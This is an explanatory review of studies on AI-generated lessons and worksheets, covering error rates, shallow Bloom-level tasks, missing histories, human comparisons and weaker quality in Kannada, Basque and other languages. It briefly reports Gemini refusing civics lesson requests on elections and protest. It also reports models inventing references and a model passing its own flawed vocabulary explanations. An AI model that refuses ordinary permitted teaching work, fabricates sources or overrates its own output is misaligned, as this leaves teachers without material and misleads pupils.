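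Invented sources could do particular damage in history. If a teacher asks for a lesson comparing two letters about Shays' Rebellion and the model invents the letters, pupils practise source analysis on fake documents. The best available figure for invented sources comes from chemistry. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) cites a university course run by Sevryugina and Vargas in which only about half of the generated references were real and correctly cited. The other half weren't all invented, because a real article cited with the wrong details would also fail. Tools that search the web can link to actual pages, which should reduce invention, but a teacher still has to open the page to check that it supports the claim.

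Perhaps more often, a model gives no source at all. In *Beyond Text* (2025), American teachers used a model to create classroom materials with facts about animals, nutrition and planets. The researchers found the facts accurate, but the model cited its source only once. A missing source hardly matters for the mass of a planet, which teachers can look up in any reference book, but a claim about what a local politician said in 1786 is much harder to check without one. The rarity of such facts also makes errors more likely, as Kalai and colleagues' analysis of hallucination predicts.

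### Language teaching

Language teaching has several error counts, most of them small. Question format seems to make a large difference. *DIY-MKG* (2025), a vocabulary-learning system, generated 50 Spanish questions in each of two formats. GPT-4.1 judged 98% of the multiple-choice questions correct, but only 82% of the fill-in-the-blank ones. A blank often accepts more than one word, so a good answer can differ from the key. For example, "She ___ to school every day" could take "walks", "goes" or "cycles". Multiple choice limits this risk because the writer controls the alternatives.

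In *From Model to Classroom* (2025), experts accepted 33 of 45 Portuguese reading questions written by people, and the same number of those written by GPT-4o and Gemma 2. They accepted 25 of 45 from a method that wrote each question in two steps, though with so few questions chance could account for some of the difference. The human result suggests that when other studies reject a quarter of a generated set, the questions may be no worse than what pupils already get.

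*Reading.help* (2025), a tool for learners of English, explained vocabulary less reliably than grammar or comprehension. Three English experts reviewed 300 examples and judged 76% of the vocabulary explanations valid, compared with 90% for grammar and 93% for comprehension. When the model checked its own vocabulary explanations, it passed 93% of them, so it missed many of the faults the experts found. The faults it did catch included mistranslations and invented contexts. Learners would find it hard to notice a wrong meaning because they rely on the explanation for words they don't know.

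### Why a strong problem-solver can write a flawed worksheet

An exam question gives a model a complete problem with one right answer, but to write a worksheet, the model has to create the problem itself, which means choosing numbers that work, including every necessary fact and making sure only one answer is right. The error in Maria's flour problem occurred when the model wrote the problem.

Geisler and Kortemeyer give an example from a much stronger model, GPT-5.2 Thinking. When asked for a problem about a toy car on a loop-the-loop, the model wrote three sound questions and later solved them correctly. It also added an optional part about friction, with the hint that the force between the car and the track is roughly *mg + mv²/R*, where *m* is the car's mass, *v* its speed, *R* the loop's radius and *g* the acceleration due to gravity. The formula is correct at the bottom of the loop.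 At the top, a car that only just completes the loop doesn't press on the track, but the formula gives a force of twice its weight. Testing the model's answers to the first three questions would have missed this error because it was in the optional part, which nobody had requested.

Models make a different kind of mistake on altered versions of familiar problems. In about 8% of the wrong answers that Kelly and colleagues analysed, the model solved the well-known version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise, and ignored the detail that had changed. Teachers often ask for such variations so that pupils can't copy last year's answer, and the answer key may then be for the original problem.

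A second model can screen generated material, but it is least reliable at catching some of the most important faults. *Elementary Math Word Problem Generation using Large Language Models* (2025) found that model judges were good at detecting incomplete sentences and unsuitable topics, but their scores matched human ratings poorly on whether problems were solvable and suited to the grade.

### Do newer models make fewer errors?

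Newer models do better on identical questions. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded on all 16 tries 50% of the time, and its successor, Fable 5.2, did so 74% of the time. The score rose from 83% with GPT-6 Astra to 92% with GPT-6.2 Astra. School science answers have probably improved too, given the clean result for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the filters make it impossible to say by how much.

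The evidence is weaker for whole worksheets because studies of old and new models used different tasks, prompts and reviewers. The difference between GPT-4o's 1.2% of wrong answers in mathematics and Claude Sonnet 4.6's zero in science therefore doesn't measure progress. *StudentBench* (2026) compares recent models on the same work, and its expert tutors judged practice problems partly on the accuracy of their examples and answer keys. But the tutors chose between pairs of lesson plans, so the results rank the models without giving error rates.

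## Are generated lessons well designed for learning?

Reviewers have found that generated lesson plans tend to be orderly and complete but undemanding. Many are free of errors but give pupils little to do except listen and repeat. Most of the reviewed plans came from 2024 and 2025 models, often with short prompts. Models can write more demanding material when a teacher specifies it, but not reliably.

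### What pupils would do in 310 civics lessons

In August 2024, Trust and colleagues had ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot write lessons for all 53 standards in the Massachusetts eighth-grade civics curriculum. The researchers gave each chatbot two one-line prompts per standard, one for a lesson plan and one for a "highly interactive" lesson plan, and kept the first answer to each. This produced 310 plans with 2,230 activities.

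Gemini refused requests on seven standards, including ones on elections and political protest, probably because Google had restricted its answers about elections that year. Only eight of its 106 plans are missing, so it must have answered one of the two prompts for most of those standards.

The researchers assigned each activity a level of Bloom's taxonomy based on what pupils would do, regardless of its heading. For example, ChatGPT's plan on checks and balances includes a "Group Activity and Analysis" in which pupils read a primary source, answer questions about it and discuss it. The researchers coded this as "understand" because pupils only have to show that they have followed what the teacher presented. Comparing and contrasting two sources would have counted as analysis. If a section listed several tasks, the researchers coded only the most demanding one, which if anything makes the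 chatbots' plans look more demanding than they are.

| Level | In-class activities | Homework and extension activities | Share of all activities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remember | 1,002 | 8 | 45% |
| Understand | 378 | 84 | 21% |
| Apply | 412 | 133 | 24% |
| Analyse | 72 | 13 | 4% |
| Evaluate | 30 | 1 | 1% |
| Create | 38 | 60 | 4% |

Most of the "remember" activities are quick warm-up questions and presentations by the teacher. Only 10% of all activities reach the three higher levels. By Trust and colleagues' own counts, about two-thirds of these higher-order activities (140 of 214) were part of the lesson itself, although they write that most opportunities for higher-order thinking came as homework or extension tasks. Higher-order activities did make up a larger share of homework and extension tasks (25%) than of in-class activities (7%). Gemini accounts for most of this gap, because 55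 of its 65 extension activities were at the higher levels. Its extension sections often listed several options, so the coding rule probably raised that number.

The plans also share one format, with a warm-up, about four activities, and then a reflection and an assessment. Lessons on the three branches of government and on political protest both follow it. A fixed format isn't necessarily a fault, and Karnataka's education department requires one, but it is more of a problem when the tasks repeat too. Fifteen of Gemini's plans have pupils create a hypothetical scenario and analyse the topic of the day, and this task makes up about a quarter of Gemini's "create" activities.

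### How far the civics result reaches

The 10% figure is low partly because every lesson contains routine parts. The average plan has about seven activities, and the warm-up, presentation and closing reflection will nearly always count as lower-order, so a plan with one demanding task would score only about 14%. However, at least 170 of the 310 plans have no higher-order in-class activities, since there are only 140 such activities across all the plans.

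The prompts are a more serious limitation. They gave only the name of each standard, such as "The Articles of Confederation and Shays' Rebellion", which has no verb to indicate whether pupils should describe the rebellion or judge it. This left the depth to the models, and they set it low. The words "highly interactive" did little to raise it. In Gemini's plans, they cut the share of "remember" activities from 61% to 43%, but the share of "create" activities also fell, from 9% to 8%.

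Some of the coding is debatable. Trust and colleagues put role plays and debates with assigned positions at the "apply" level because pupils work from the teacher's material and directions. Another reviewer might count arguing a case as evaluation, which would raise the higher-order share. The four researchers settled disagreements by discussion and don't report a kappa, so it is hard to tell how often they first disagreed.

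The civics study also did not compare the generated lessons with lessons written by people. It cites a 1999 study in which first-year teachers often set objectives at the lowest level of the taxonomy. The civics study is therefore good evidence that short prompts produced undemanding plans in 2024, but not that those plans were less demanding than the ones teachers would otherwise have used.

### When recall is the right task

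A low Bloom level suits some lessons. Pupils can't judge whether Massachusetts was right to put down Shays' Rebellion until they know what the farmers did and why. A lesson that introduces these facts may reasonably consist of explanation and recall, and pupils can debate the question the next day. Quick recall questions at the start of a lesson can also remind pupils of what they need for harder work.

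Generated material can also demand too much of learners. *From Memorization to Creation* (2026) tested models on 20,700 generated questions and found that most models drifted towards higher-order questions even when the prompt set a lower level. This may overload learners, according to the study. The finding seems to contradict the civics result, but Trust and colleagues requested whole lessons without specifying a level, while this test requested single questions at a given level. Together, the two results suggest that models are poor at matching the right level of demand and can set it too low or too high.

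A fairer test would compare each activity with the depth its standard requires, so that a "remember" task would count as a fault only if the standard required more.

The case against the civics plans is stronger for a whole course than for a single lesson. If a teacher taught all 53 standards from plans like these, pupils would do about 330 class activities over the year, and only about 24 of them would involve analysing, evaluating or creating.

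### Missing people and events

Trust and colleagues also checked whose experiences the lessons included. They used a four-level scale by the education scholar James Banks:

- **Contributions:** the lesson mentions notable individuals or holidays.
- **Additive:** it adds material on a group but leaves the main account unchanged.
- **Transformation:** pupils study events from the viewpoint of people whom the usual account leaves out.
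- **Social action:** pupils act on a problem they have studied.

Most of the activities (94%) had no specific multicultural content, so no level applied to them. Nearly all the rest were additive. One activity reached the transformation level, and none reached social action.

The 94% figure is hard to interpret because it includes warm-up questions and lessons on topics such as the structure of local government. The researchers expected diverse content mainly in six standards whose wording invites it, but they give no separate percentage for those. Their examples are more persuasive. A ChatGPT plan on civil rights relating to race, gender and disability did not mention any women's or disability rights activists, any landmark court cases on these rights, or the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990. Plans on citizens' rights did not mention when Black Americans (1868) and Native Americans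 (1924) gained citizenship.

These gaps are harder to repair than shallow tasks because a teacher can see that a worksheet only requires copying, but must already know the history to notice that a law or a person is missing. Clark and van Kessel (2024), in *I, for One, Welcome Our New Computer Overlords*, examined chatbot lessons on Martin Luther King Jr., the Indian Removal Act and climate change. Trust and colleagues report that Clark and van Kessel concluded such lessons can give teachers new ideas and sources, but that using them uncritically risks repeating problematic accounts.

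Existing material has similar gaps. A 2024 study that Trust and colleagues cite found that lessons on Teachers Pay Teachers, an online marketplace, emphasised patriotic symbols such as the Liberty Bell and ignored marginalised groups. *Mixed-Method Analysis of Preservice Teachers' Evaluation of AI-Generated Social Justice Lesson Plans*, presented in April 2026, cautions against assuming that additional prompts and details will improve AI-generated plans.

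### A longer prompt, but still mostly recall

Liu (2025), in *An Evaluation of the Pedagogical Soundness and Usability of AI-Generated Lesson Plans*, repeated the test in physics with newer models and fuller prompts. Five models (Grok 4, DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5) each wrote three plans for a 60-minute high-school lesson on the electromagnetic spectrum. The three prompts arranged the same information in different formats. All of them specified clear objectives, hands-on demonstrations, support for mixed abilities and a closing reflection, but not a level of thinking.

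Software found the main verb in each learning objective and looked up its Bloom level in a list. Averaged over the five models, about 76% of the objectives were at the "remember" or "understand" level, and 17% were at the three higher levels. Liu calls higher-order verbs "extremely rare", which is too strong for some models, since "analyse" verbs made up 29% of Claude's objectives and 26% of DeepSeek's. Gemini had no higher-order objectives, although it had the largest share of higher-order activities in the civics study.

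Liu's percentages aren't comparable with those for civics, because Liu's describe objectives and the civics figures describe pupils' activities. The two studies also classify some verbs differently. For example, Liu lists "compare" under "understand", whereas Trust and colleagues treat comparing and contrasting as analysis. Counting verbs also can't show whether an objective is more demanding than the task set for it.

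The study also used software to measure accuracy, alignment and readability. It found no false statements about physics, but the software mostly checked a short list of equations and constants, and it counted omissions as errors. Each model's average similarity to the American science standards was between 0.06 and 0.11. Liu describes this as moderate alignment, although anything below 0.20 is weak on the study's own scale. The low scores are unsurprising, because the prompts hadn't mentioned those standards. Readability ranged from about grade 9 for DeepSeek to university level for Claude, which matters little for a document that only the teacher reads.

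The study used only one topic and one plan for each pairing of model and prompt, so it can't show which prompt format works best. It's also uncertain when the plans were generated, because Liu reports June 2025, before GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 had been released. Still, the result is consistent with the civics study and adds that a detailed prompt didn't produce demanding objectives when it didn't specify the level of thinking.

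### Generated plans against human ones

How a generated plan compares with a human one depends on who wrote the human one. The teacher educators in *Bots and Beginners* preferred ChatGPT's plans to those of student teachers. *Can ChatGPT Make Quality Social Studies Lesson Plans?* (Kessner and Kaka, 2025) compares three plans by ChatGPT with three by student teachers, on gay rights, civics and the Civil Rights Movement. ChatGPT's plans were better organised, and their assessments matched their objectives more closely. The student teachers' plans more often had historical nuance and richer inquiry, though not consistently.

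Reviewers gave ChatGPT's plans higher scores for including inquiry, but their comments often described that inquiry as surface-level or formulaic. Plans may have earned points under the rubric for having any inquiry activity, even an unproductive one.

Lesson plans by professional curriculum designers are a tougher comparison. In *Connecting Feedback to Choice*, Sarkar, Sun and colleagues (2025) had 16 mathematics educators, each with more than ten years' experience, compare 529 pairs of lesson plans between March and July 2024 without knowing who or what had written them. The human plans came from free online collections such as Illustrative Mathematics. The others came from GPT-4, with prompts that built the lesson section by section, and from Llama 2 13B, a small open model the team had fine-tuned on expert plans. Each request included the standard, a title and two or three learning objectives,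 so the models were given far more information than in the civics study.

| | Chose the human plan over GPT-4's | Chose the human plan over Llama 2's |
|---|---|---|
| **By part of the lesson** | | |
| Warm-up | 64% | 57% |
| Main tasks | 67% | 60% |
| Closing activity | 40% | 42% |
| Overall quality | 64% | 56% |
| **By grade, all four measures** | | |
| Elementary school | 62% | 65% |
| Middle school | 46% | 49% |
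| High school | about 59% | 41% |

The educators preferred the designers' plans overall, most clearly for the main tasks, where pupils do most of their learning. They preferred the generated plans only for the closing activity, which is short and fairly standard. In their comments, they praised the designers' plans for including group work, prompting pupils to discuss mathematics together, and supporting pupils with disabilities or those still learning English. They often described the generated plans as neutral on such support, meaning that the plans offered little of it.

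Sarkar and colleagues conclude that generated plans become more competitive in higher grades, which holds for Llama 2 but not for GPT-4. Human plans again did better than GPT-4's in high school, based on a figure calculated from the overall result and the other two grade levels. The middle-school results come from only 28 pairs for GPT-4 and 38 for Llama 2, so chance could explain them.

The 64% overall preference over GPT-4 is more reliable, with a margin of error of about 7 points on 206 pairs. The 56% preference over Llama 2 is within the margin of error of an even split. Both margins would be wider if they accounted for only 16 people making all the choices. The human plans may also have been at a disadvantage, because the models wrote a plan for each request, while a search program picked the closest existing human plan, which may not have matched the request as well.

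Music teachers in a 2024 study by Cooper, which *GenAITEd Ghana* summarises, likewise scored human-written plans higher than AI-written ones, though they struggled to tell them apart.

The lesson plans generated in 2024 were plausibly better organised than a beginner's but weaker than a professional's. A new teacher with no materials could benefit from such a plan, while a school with a well-designed curriculum could be worse off if it switched to generated plans.

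### Asking for better teaching

Trust and Maloy recommend prompts that specify the kind of thinking a lesson should require of students, but their study didn't test any. Other researchers have tested such prompts, with mixed results.

The choice of prompt can improve individual generated questions. In *High-Order Question Generation in a Multilingual Educational Context* (2026), teachers judged questions generated from several kinds of prompt. The most effective prompts for producing higher-order questions were based on Bloom's "evaluate" level or on divergent questioning, which invites several possible answers.

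Whole lessons are harder to control through prompts. Großmann, Koberstein-Schwarz and colleagues (2025), in *Lesson planning with ChatGPT for inquiry-based biology instruction*, prompted GPT-4o for 60 plans that would teach pupils how science works, through practices such as microscopy, experimenting and modelling. They scored the plans on ten criteria, with a kappa of 0.67 between raters. Only five plans earned 75% or more of the available points, and 22 earned less than half. The content was accurate, but many plans drifted from scientific inquiry to teaching facts about biology, even though the prompts had stated the aim. The plans also did little to address pupils' existing ideas about how scientists work.

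Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Pedagogical Biases in AI-Powered Educational Tools*, studied 90 lesson plans for grade 8 mathematics, science and history from GPT-4 and two products for teachers, MagicSchool and SchoolAI. The products had the same weaknesses as GPT-4, a general model. In plans from all three, the teacher controlled nearly everything. Pupils worked quietly on a worksheet or joined groups that the teacher had chosen, and classroom talk was most often the repetition of facts. Discussion often appeared at the start of SchoolAI's lessons and then faded.

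Chen and colleagues then built their own generator on GPT-4, with a prompt that defined student agency as pupils' capacity to set goals and make choices about their learning. Its plans let pupils choose topics and ways to present their work, and included more self-assessment and peer assessment. The plans scored significantly higher on agency, but the researchers had based the prompt on the same framework they used for scoring. The higher scores show that GPT-4 can follow a definition of good teaching, but not that pupils would learn more from the plans.

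The same prompt can also produce very different lessons. In *ChatGPT in foreign language lesson plan creation*, Dornburg and Davin (2024) ran five increasingly specific prompts ten times each. The plans were generally good, but more specific prompts didn't always produce better ones. Some plans had pupils recite scripted dialogues, an older method that research has since rejected, while others focused on real communication. A teacher who gets a dated lesson may therefore do as well by asking for another draft as by adding detail to the prompt.

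Another option is to divide the planning into steps. *From Knowing to Teaching* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes TeachCraft, a system with three components. One sorts source documents by teaching purpose, another orders the objectives from basic to advanced, and the last writes the materials to a common structure. Human reviewers preferred its lessons in 67.8% of comparisons with eight other methods, and a model judge preferred them in 79.6%. Removing any of the three components lowered quality.

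### Differences between current models

Studies of recent models disagree about whether the choice of model matters. In *A comparison of lessons planned by different publicly available large language models* (Meixner, Tristram and colleagues, 2026), teaching experts rated physical-education lesson plans on the basketball layup from GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini. The median rating was "acceptable" (3 out of 5) in 64 of 84 cases, and the three models' plans differed on only two of the 28 criteria.

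By contrast, the 51 expert tutors in *StudentBench* found clear differences among models available in summer 2026. They compared pairs of plans for students preparing for the GRE, an American graduate admissions test. Both plans in a pair were based on the same student's mistakes on a practice test. The tutors judged whether a plan covered the right concepts, grouped them sensibly, put the most important first, divided the time well and taught useful test strategies. They most often preferred plans from Anthropic's models, particularly Opus.

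The method probably explains part of the disagreement, because a reviewer can give two plans the same 3 out of 5 and still prefer one. The *StudentBench* tutors compared plans side by side in 2,028 reviews, and the ranking excludes ties. Their ranking may not apply to schools, because a plan for one adult preparing for an exam needs no group work, class discussion or support for mixed abilities. These are the features for which Sarkar's educators preferred human plans.

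## Does quality hold in languages other than English?

Generated material tends to be weaker in languages with little training text, especially in its wording and local detail. The largest gap comes from Shiksha Copilot, the lesson-planning assistant for government schools in Karnataka. Curators changed about 4% of the passages in its English plans and 94% in its Kannada plans. However, a separate program had translated the Kannada plans from English, so the gap partly reflects the quality of the translation.

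### Why quality can fall

A model learns a language from text written in it, and far more text is available in English than in most other languages. Indian languages together make up less than 1% of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages used in training, according to Manoj, Rachamalla and colleagues (2025) in *BhashaKritika*. Hindi is the third most spoken language in the world, but it isn't among the 20 languages with the most text in the archive. Researchers call a language "low-resource" if it has little digital text for training, however many people speak it. Pashto has 45 to 55 million speakers but is at level 1 on a common 0-to-5 scale of digital resources.

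Some systems avoid the shortage by writing in English and translating the result, but this creates other faults. *Pragyaan* (2025) describes how direct translation from English often breaks the connecting words and honorifics that many Indian languages rely on. Models also tend to skip verb phrases or subordinate clauses in long sentences, which in a science lesson could remove the condition under which a rule holds.

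School subjects also have their own vocabulary. Kannada mathematics textbooks call multiplication *guṇākāra* and symmetry *samamiti*, terms that are uncommon in everyday Kannada. An understandable translation can still use a word that pupils won't find in their textbook or examination. Models have had little chance to learn such terms because they appear in relatively few texts.

### From an English draft to a Kannada lesson

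Dennison and colleagues deployed Shiksha Copilot from December 2024 to March 2025 with 1,043 teachers in 757 public schools. The schools all taught in Kannada, and some also had English-medium classes. Fifteen English-medium and eight Kannada-medium curators prepared the plans, which covered grades 5 to 10. Each plan went through the following steps:

1. Software split the official textbooks into searchable passages.
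2. GPT-4o drafted learning objectives, and an English-medium curator corrected them.
3. GPT-4o wrote an English plan from the corrected objectives and the relevant textbook passages, following the five phases that the state requires.
4. A curator reviewed the plan block by block. A block might be an activity, an explanation or a set of questions.
5. A translation model turned the plan into Kannada.
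6. A Kannada-medium curator checked the grammar, terminology and style.
7. Teachers made their own copies and could change them.

The translator was Sarvam-1, a small model for Indian languages. The team had trained it further on educational text, including matching sentences from English and Kannada textbooks and example lesson plans that local teachers had put together. The translations still needed heavy correction, even though this training had covered some textbook vocabulary.

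Curators considered the objectives the weakest part of the English drafts. For a grade 10 lesson on the reflection of light, GPT-4o proposed three, which were to understand reflection, explain its laws and describe how light behaves on polished surfaces. The curator expanded these to seven, adding the images mirrors form and the difference between concave and convex mirrors. One curator thought revising the objectives required an expert teacher, but that an ordinary teacher could spot the two or three small faults in a finished plan.

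### What the curators changed in English

Curators rated 96.13% of the 7,744 English blocks suitable for classroom use. Another 3.53% needed minor adjustments, and 0.34% were unusable because of technical errors such as incomplete text. The curators edited 314 blocks, or 4.1%. About 70% of these edits only affected formatting, so the curators changed the content of roughly 92 blocks, or 1.2% of the total. Many of these content changes corrected the answer options in multiple-choice questions.

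These figures count curators' edits, so they leave out any errors the curators missed. Dennison and colleagues' published sample of a curated plan, on the reflection of light, includes a multiple-choice question with two correct answers. Students must choose the option that is *not* a use of convex mirrors, but two of the options, telescopes that gather more light and shaving mirrors that enlarge the face, use concave mirrors. The plan also places the angles of incidence and reflection in the same plane as the mirror's surface, when they lie in a plane perpendicular to it. One plan isn't enough to estimate an error rate for the other 964, but it shows that a curator's approval is weak evidence of accuracy.

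The share of edited blocks ranged from 0.82% in social science to 6.16% in English. Mathematics curators mostly corrected wrong or repeated answer options, whereas the edits in English were largely a matter of taste. One curator edited nothing and another edited 16.67% of blocks, and the variance between curators was almost four times the variance between subjects. Only one curator reviewed each plan, so a low edit rate could mean a good draft or a lenient curator.

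### What the curators changed in Kannada

Curators edited 94.4% of the blocks in the 26 Kannada plans, and only 2.5% of the edited blocks had formatting changes alone. The teaching structure was mostly sound, but long sentences often became incoherent, and literal translations sounded unnatural. Many corrections replaced single words.

| Translator's wording | Curators' wording | Fault |
|---|---|---|
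| *guṇikānta* | *guṇākāra* (multiplication) | Wrong word |
| *samarūpate* (uniformity) | *samamiti* (symmetry) | Related word with a different meaning |
| *kannadigaḷu* (glasses) | *darpaṇagaḷu* (mirrors) | Imprecise word |
| *svātantrya hōrāṭa* (freedom fight) | *svātantrya saṅgrāma* (freedom struggle) | Not the usual textbook term |
| *vinimaya paddhati* (exchange system) | *vastuvinimaya paddhati* (barter system) | Too vague |
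| *oxygen cakra* (oxygen cycle) | Standard Kannada terminology | Mixture of English and Kannada |

Some of these mistakes matter much more than others. A pupil can probably follow a history lesson that uses the less common word for "struggle", but confusing uniformity with symmetry changes the meaning. Mathematics had the highest edit rate, at 99.0% of blocks, followed by science at 97.2% and social science at 88.9%. Mathematics often looks strongest in the accuracy studies, but a model can calculate correctly while the translator gets the name of the operation wrong.

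### How teachers used the plans

Teachers rated about 85% of the plans "very good", 13% as needing some improvement and 2% as not meeting requirements. The "very good" share was 87% for English plans and 81% for Kannada plans. Teachers rated the plans after curation, so the ratings reflect the work of both the model and the curators. Review appears to have removed most of the language gap, since few teachers rejected a plan in either language.

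Teachers created about 5,540 copies of the curated plans but edited only 85 of them (1.5%) on the platform. For Kannada plans, they edited 19 of 1,480 copies (1.3%). In interviews, teachers described adapting the plans mentally, drawing on their experience and on material from colleagues, training sessions and WhatsApp groups. Newer teachers followed the written plan more closely. The extent of this adaptation is unknown because the logs did not record it and the researchers did not observe lessons.

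Teachers also seem to have done some translation that the logs did not record. About 73% of the logged copies came from English plans, although all the teachers taught in Kannada. When a lesson had no Kannada version, they worked from the English one, which avoided the translator's mistakes but meant they had to supply the Kannada terms themselves.

Much of the tool's appeal was that it saved time on paperwork. Teachers used to spend 45 to 90 minutes on each written plan their schools required. With the tool, most finished in under 15 minutes, although some schools still required them to copy the plan out by hand. About 61% of users opened the tool on only one day and made 2.6 plans on average, often to cover the whole term. Those who returned on other days made 9.8 on average.

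The 406 teachers who answered surveys before and after the pilot reported spending 2.02 fewer hours a week on lesson planning. More active users reported saving 2.64 hours and less active users 1.50 hours. If the less active group consists of the one-day users, the 1.50-hour figure is hard to reconcile with the logs. Saving 75 minutes on each of 2.6 plans comes to about 3.3 hours in total, or 20 minutes a week over a ten-week term. Ready-made activities and test questions could explain some of the difference, but so could faulty memory or a lighter workload late in the school year. Without a comparison group, the survey can't separate these explanations.

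### How much of the gap belongs to Kannada?

Only 26 Kannada plans were studied, but an edit rate of 94% across them would be extremely unlikely if the translator had needed correction in only a few blocks per plan. Differences between curators can't easily explain the rate either, since even the most active English curator edited only about 17% of blocks. However, 26 plans are too few to represent every grade and topic, and the 965 English plans covered far more material.

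A more serious limitation is that the two groups of curators had different jobs. English curators checked whether a plan was accurate, clear and practical. Kannada curators received a plan that had already passed this review, and mainly checked its language. A block counted as edited whether one word was changed or all of it was rewritten. The 94% therefore measures how often the Kannada was edited, not how much of it was unusable.

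Dennison and colleagues also did not have GPT-4o write the same plans directly in Kannada, which would have separated the translator's faults from the language model's. Nor did they ask curators to edit plans that Kannada-speaking teachers had written, which would have shown how much a careful editor changes in ordinary material.

### Translating or writing directly

Manoj and colleagues at the Indian AI company Krutrim compared the two methods while producing training text for Indian languages, much of it in the style of textbooks. They had six open models write in each language both directly and through English. Human annotators scored the texts from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written them. The table gives averages across the six models for four of the languages. The overall score also covers accuracy, length, general quality and how well the text followed the prompt.

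| Language | Grammar and readability, direct | Grammar and readability, translated | Overall, direct | Overall, translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 3.82 | 3.62 | 3.80 | 4.01 |
| Marathi | 3.42 | 2.67 | 3.40 | 3.28 |
| Malayalam | 3.12 | 2.58 | 3.31 | 2.99 |
| Kannada | 2.15 | 2.13 | 2.58 | 2.77 |

Direct writing produced more readable text than translation in Hindi, Marathi and Malayalam, but made almost no difference in Kannada, where both methods scored poorly. Manoj and colleagues chose to rely entirely on translation for only one of the ten languages, Kannada. Shiksha Copilot therefore probably could not have avoided most of its Kannada corrections just by switching to direct writing with one of these models. GPT-4o was not in the test, though, and might have done better.

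The gap between Hindi and Kannada may be partly due to stricter Kannada annotators. Comparing direct and translated text in the same language is therefore more reliable than comparing languages. The annotators also weren't necessarily teachers, so they could have accepted a fluent sentence with the wrong textbook term.

Having a model write directly in another language doesn't remove the influence of English. Valentini, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models*, looked for the traces that translation leaves in word choice, sentence length and grammar. They trained software to separate original human writing from human translations, with over 99% accuracy in German, Spanish and Greek and 87.5% in Pashto. When they applied it to text that Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B had written directly in these languages,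 the text still showed marked signs of translation.

The models' English showed some of the same signs, so part of the effect is a general machine style. Valentini and colleagues used parliamentary speeches and encyclopedia articles, not lessons. A translated style also doesn't necessarily make a lesson harder to understand, but it may explain why a grammatical text can still seem foreign to a native reader.

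### Teachers' judgements of Basque and Spanish questions

*High-Order Question Generation in a Multilingual Educational Context* is one of the few studies in which native-speaking teachers judged material that a model wrote directly in their language. GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B wrote 100 physics questions each in Basque, Spanish and English for pupils aged 12 to 16. Four science teachers from the Basque Country, native speakers of both Basque and Spanish, judged them.

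| Language | Answerable, GPT-4 | Answerable, Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| English | 88% | 80% |
| Spanish | 86% | 80% |
| Basque | 64% | 64% |

Spanish was close to English, and Basque was about 20 percentage points behind. Teachers classed 26 of the answerable Basque questions as requiring higher-order thinking, but most of these had language faults, such as a misplaced question word or mismatched grammatical forms. The Spanish questions were generally grammatical.

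Yet teachers would have used as many Basque questions as Spanish ones without changes. Multiplying the published shares gives 42 out of 100 in each language. Fewer of the Basque questions were answerable, but teachers accepted a larger share of those unchanged. They may have cared more about a question's content than its grammar, or expected to correct the wording as they read it aloud.

The source texts differed between languages, so some of the Basque gap could come from harder passages. The teachers also often disagreed. They agreed 74% of the time on whether a question was answerable, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.11, partly because most questions passed.

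### Evidence from African languages, Arabic and Portuguese

Some results from other languages are more favourable, but they use different measures. In *From Model to Classroom*, experts accepted as many of GPT-4o's Portuguese reading questions as human-written ones. Three science teachers rated the Bangla system TeachMateGPT highly. Neither study had the same reviewers compare the material with an English version, so the results don't show whether the language affected quality.

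*AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026) compared native speakers' and GPT-5.2's ratings of 100 samples of language-teaching material in ten African languages. The native speakers gave higher scores on most measures, especially teaching quality and linguistic accuracy. Scores were high for Amharic, Somali and Oromo, while the two disagreed more about Yoruba and Zulu. Either GPT-5.2 was too harsh or the native speakers were too generous. Either way, a study that relies on a model judge could misstate the gap between English and an African language.

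Automatic scores establish little about the quality of teaching material in Arabic. *ArSciKids* (2026) collected 999 science experiments from Saudi, Syrian and Jordanian primary textbooks and 2,167 multiple-choice questions from a Saudi website. The small model Gemma 3 4B scored 0.97 for single-word overlap with the reference experiments in grades 1 and 2, but only 0.44 on BLEU, which also compares sequences of words. Accuracy on the multiple-choice questions reached 100% in the test setting. None of these scores measures whether an experiment is safe, clear or suitable for six-year-olds.

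In *VQA support to Arabic Language Learning Educational Tool* (2025), human reviewers of Arabic quizzes found a question with an answer option that was not an Arabic word. They also looked at diacritics, the marks that show short vowels. Fluent readers can usually do without them, but learners need them to pronounce a new word.

### Fluent text in the wrong setting

Correct language doesn't guarantee that a lesson fits the pupils' lives. In *Who Brought Easter Eggs to Eid?*, Suchdev and Lovato (2026) asked Claude Opus 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to adapt 60 English word problems for schools in India, Pakistan and Italy. The seven target languages included Italian, Hindi, Sindhi and Sicilian. Each prompt named the country and asked the model to fit the problem to that country's culture.

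Some Bengali problems for Indian pupils used the taka, the currency of Bangladesh. Some adaptations turned an Easter egg hunt into an Eid activity. The models were better at replacing names, foods and currencies than at changing deeper assumptions, such as how a school system organises its grades. All three models chose the same replacement in only 33.5% of cases, so a pupil's worksheet depends heavily on which model the teacher uses.

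Suchdev and Lovato also measured variety with Shannon entropy:

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + … + pₙ log₂ pₙ)

Here each *p* is the share of cases in which a particular name, food or place appears. Four problems with four different names have an entropy of 2. If the adapted versions use only two names, twice each, entropy falls to 1. Entropy fell for all 21 combinations of language and model, so the adapted problems had less varied names, foods and places than the originals. However, the researchers compared the words after Google Translate had turned them back into English, which could have merged two distinct local foods into one English word and exaggerated the loss.

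Teachers who used Shiksha Copilot said it did better on regional detail. One science plan explained rust through the salty air of coastal Karnataka, and teachers liked having examples from their own state. Some found references to distant parts of Karnataka unfamiliar, and others wanted examples from the pupils' own neighbourhoods. The "beginner" tasks also sometimes assumed skills that pupils lacked. Textbooks don't describe particular pupils or their neighbourhoods, so a model can have these problems in any language.

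Adam and Lester (2025), in *How Is AI Upgrading Teachers' Roles in Low- and Middle-Income Countries?*, attribute part of the problem to the fact that local customs and conditions often aren't recorded digitally. They also describe a plan by Nigeria's Teachers Registration Council to distribute AI-generated lesson plans nationwide. The lesson plans would include Nigerian history and culture, but because they would be prepared centrally, any mistake that reviewers miss would reach every school.

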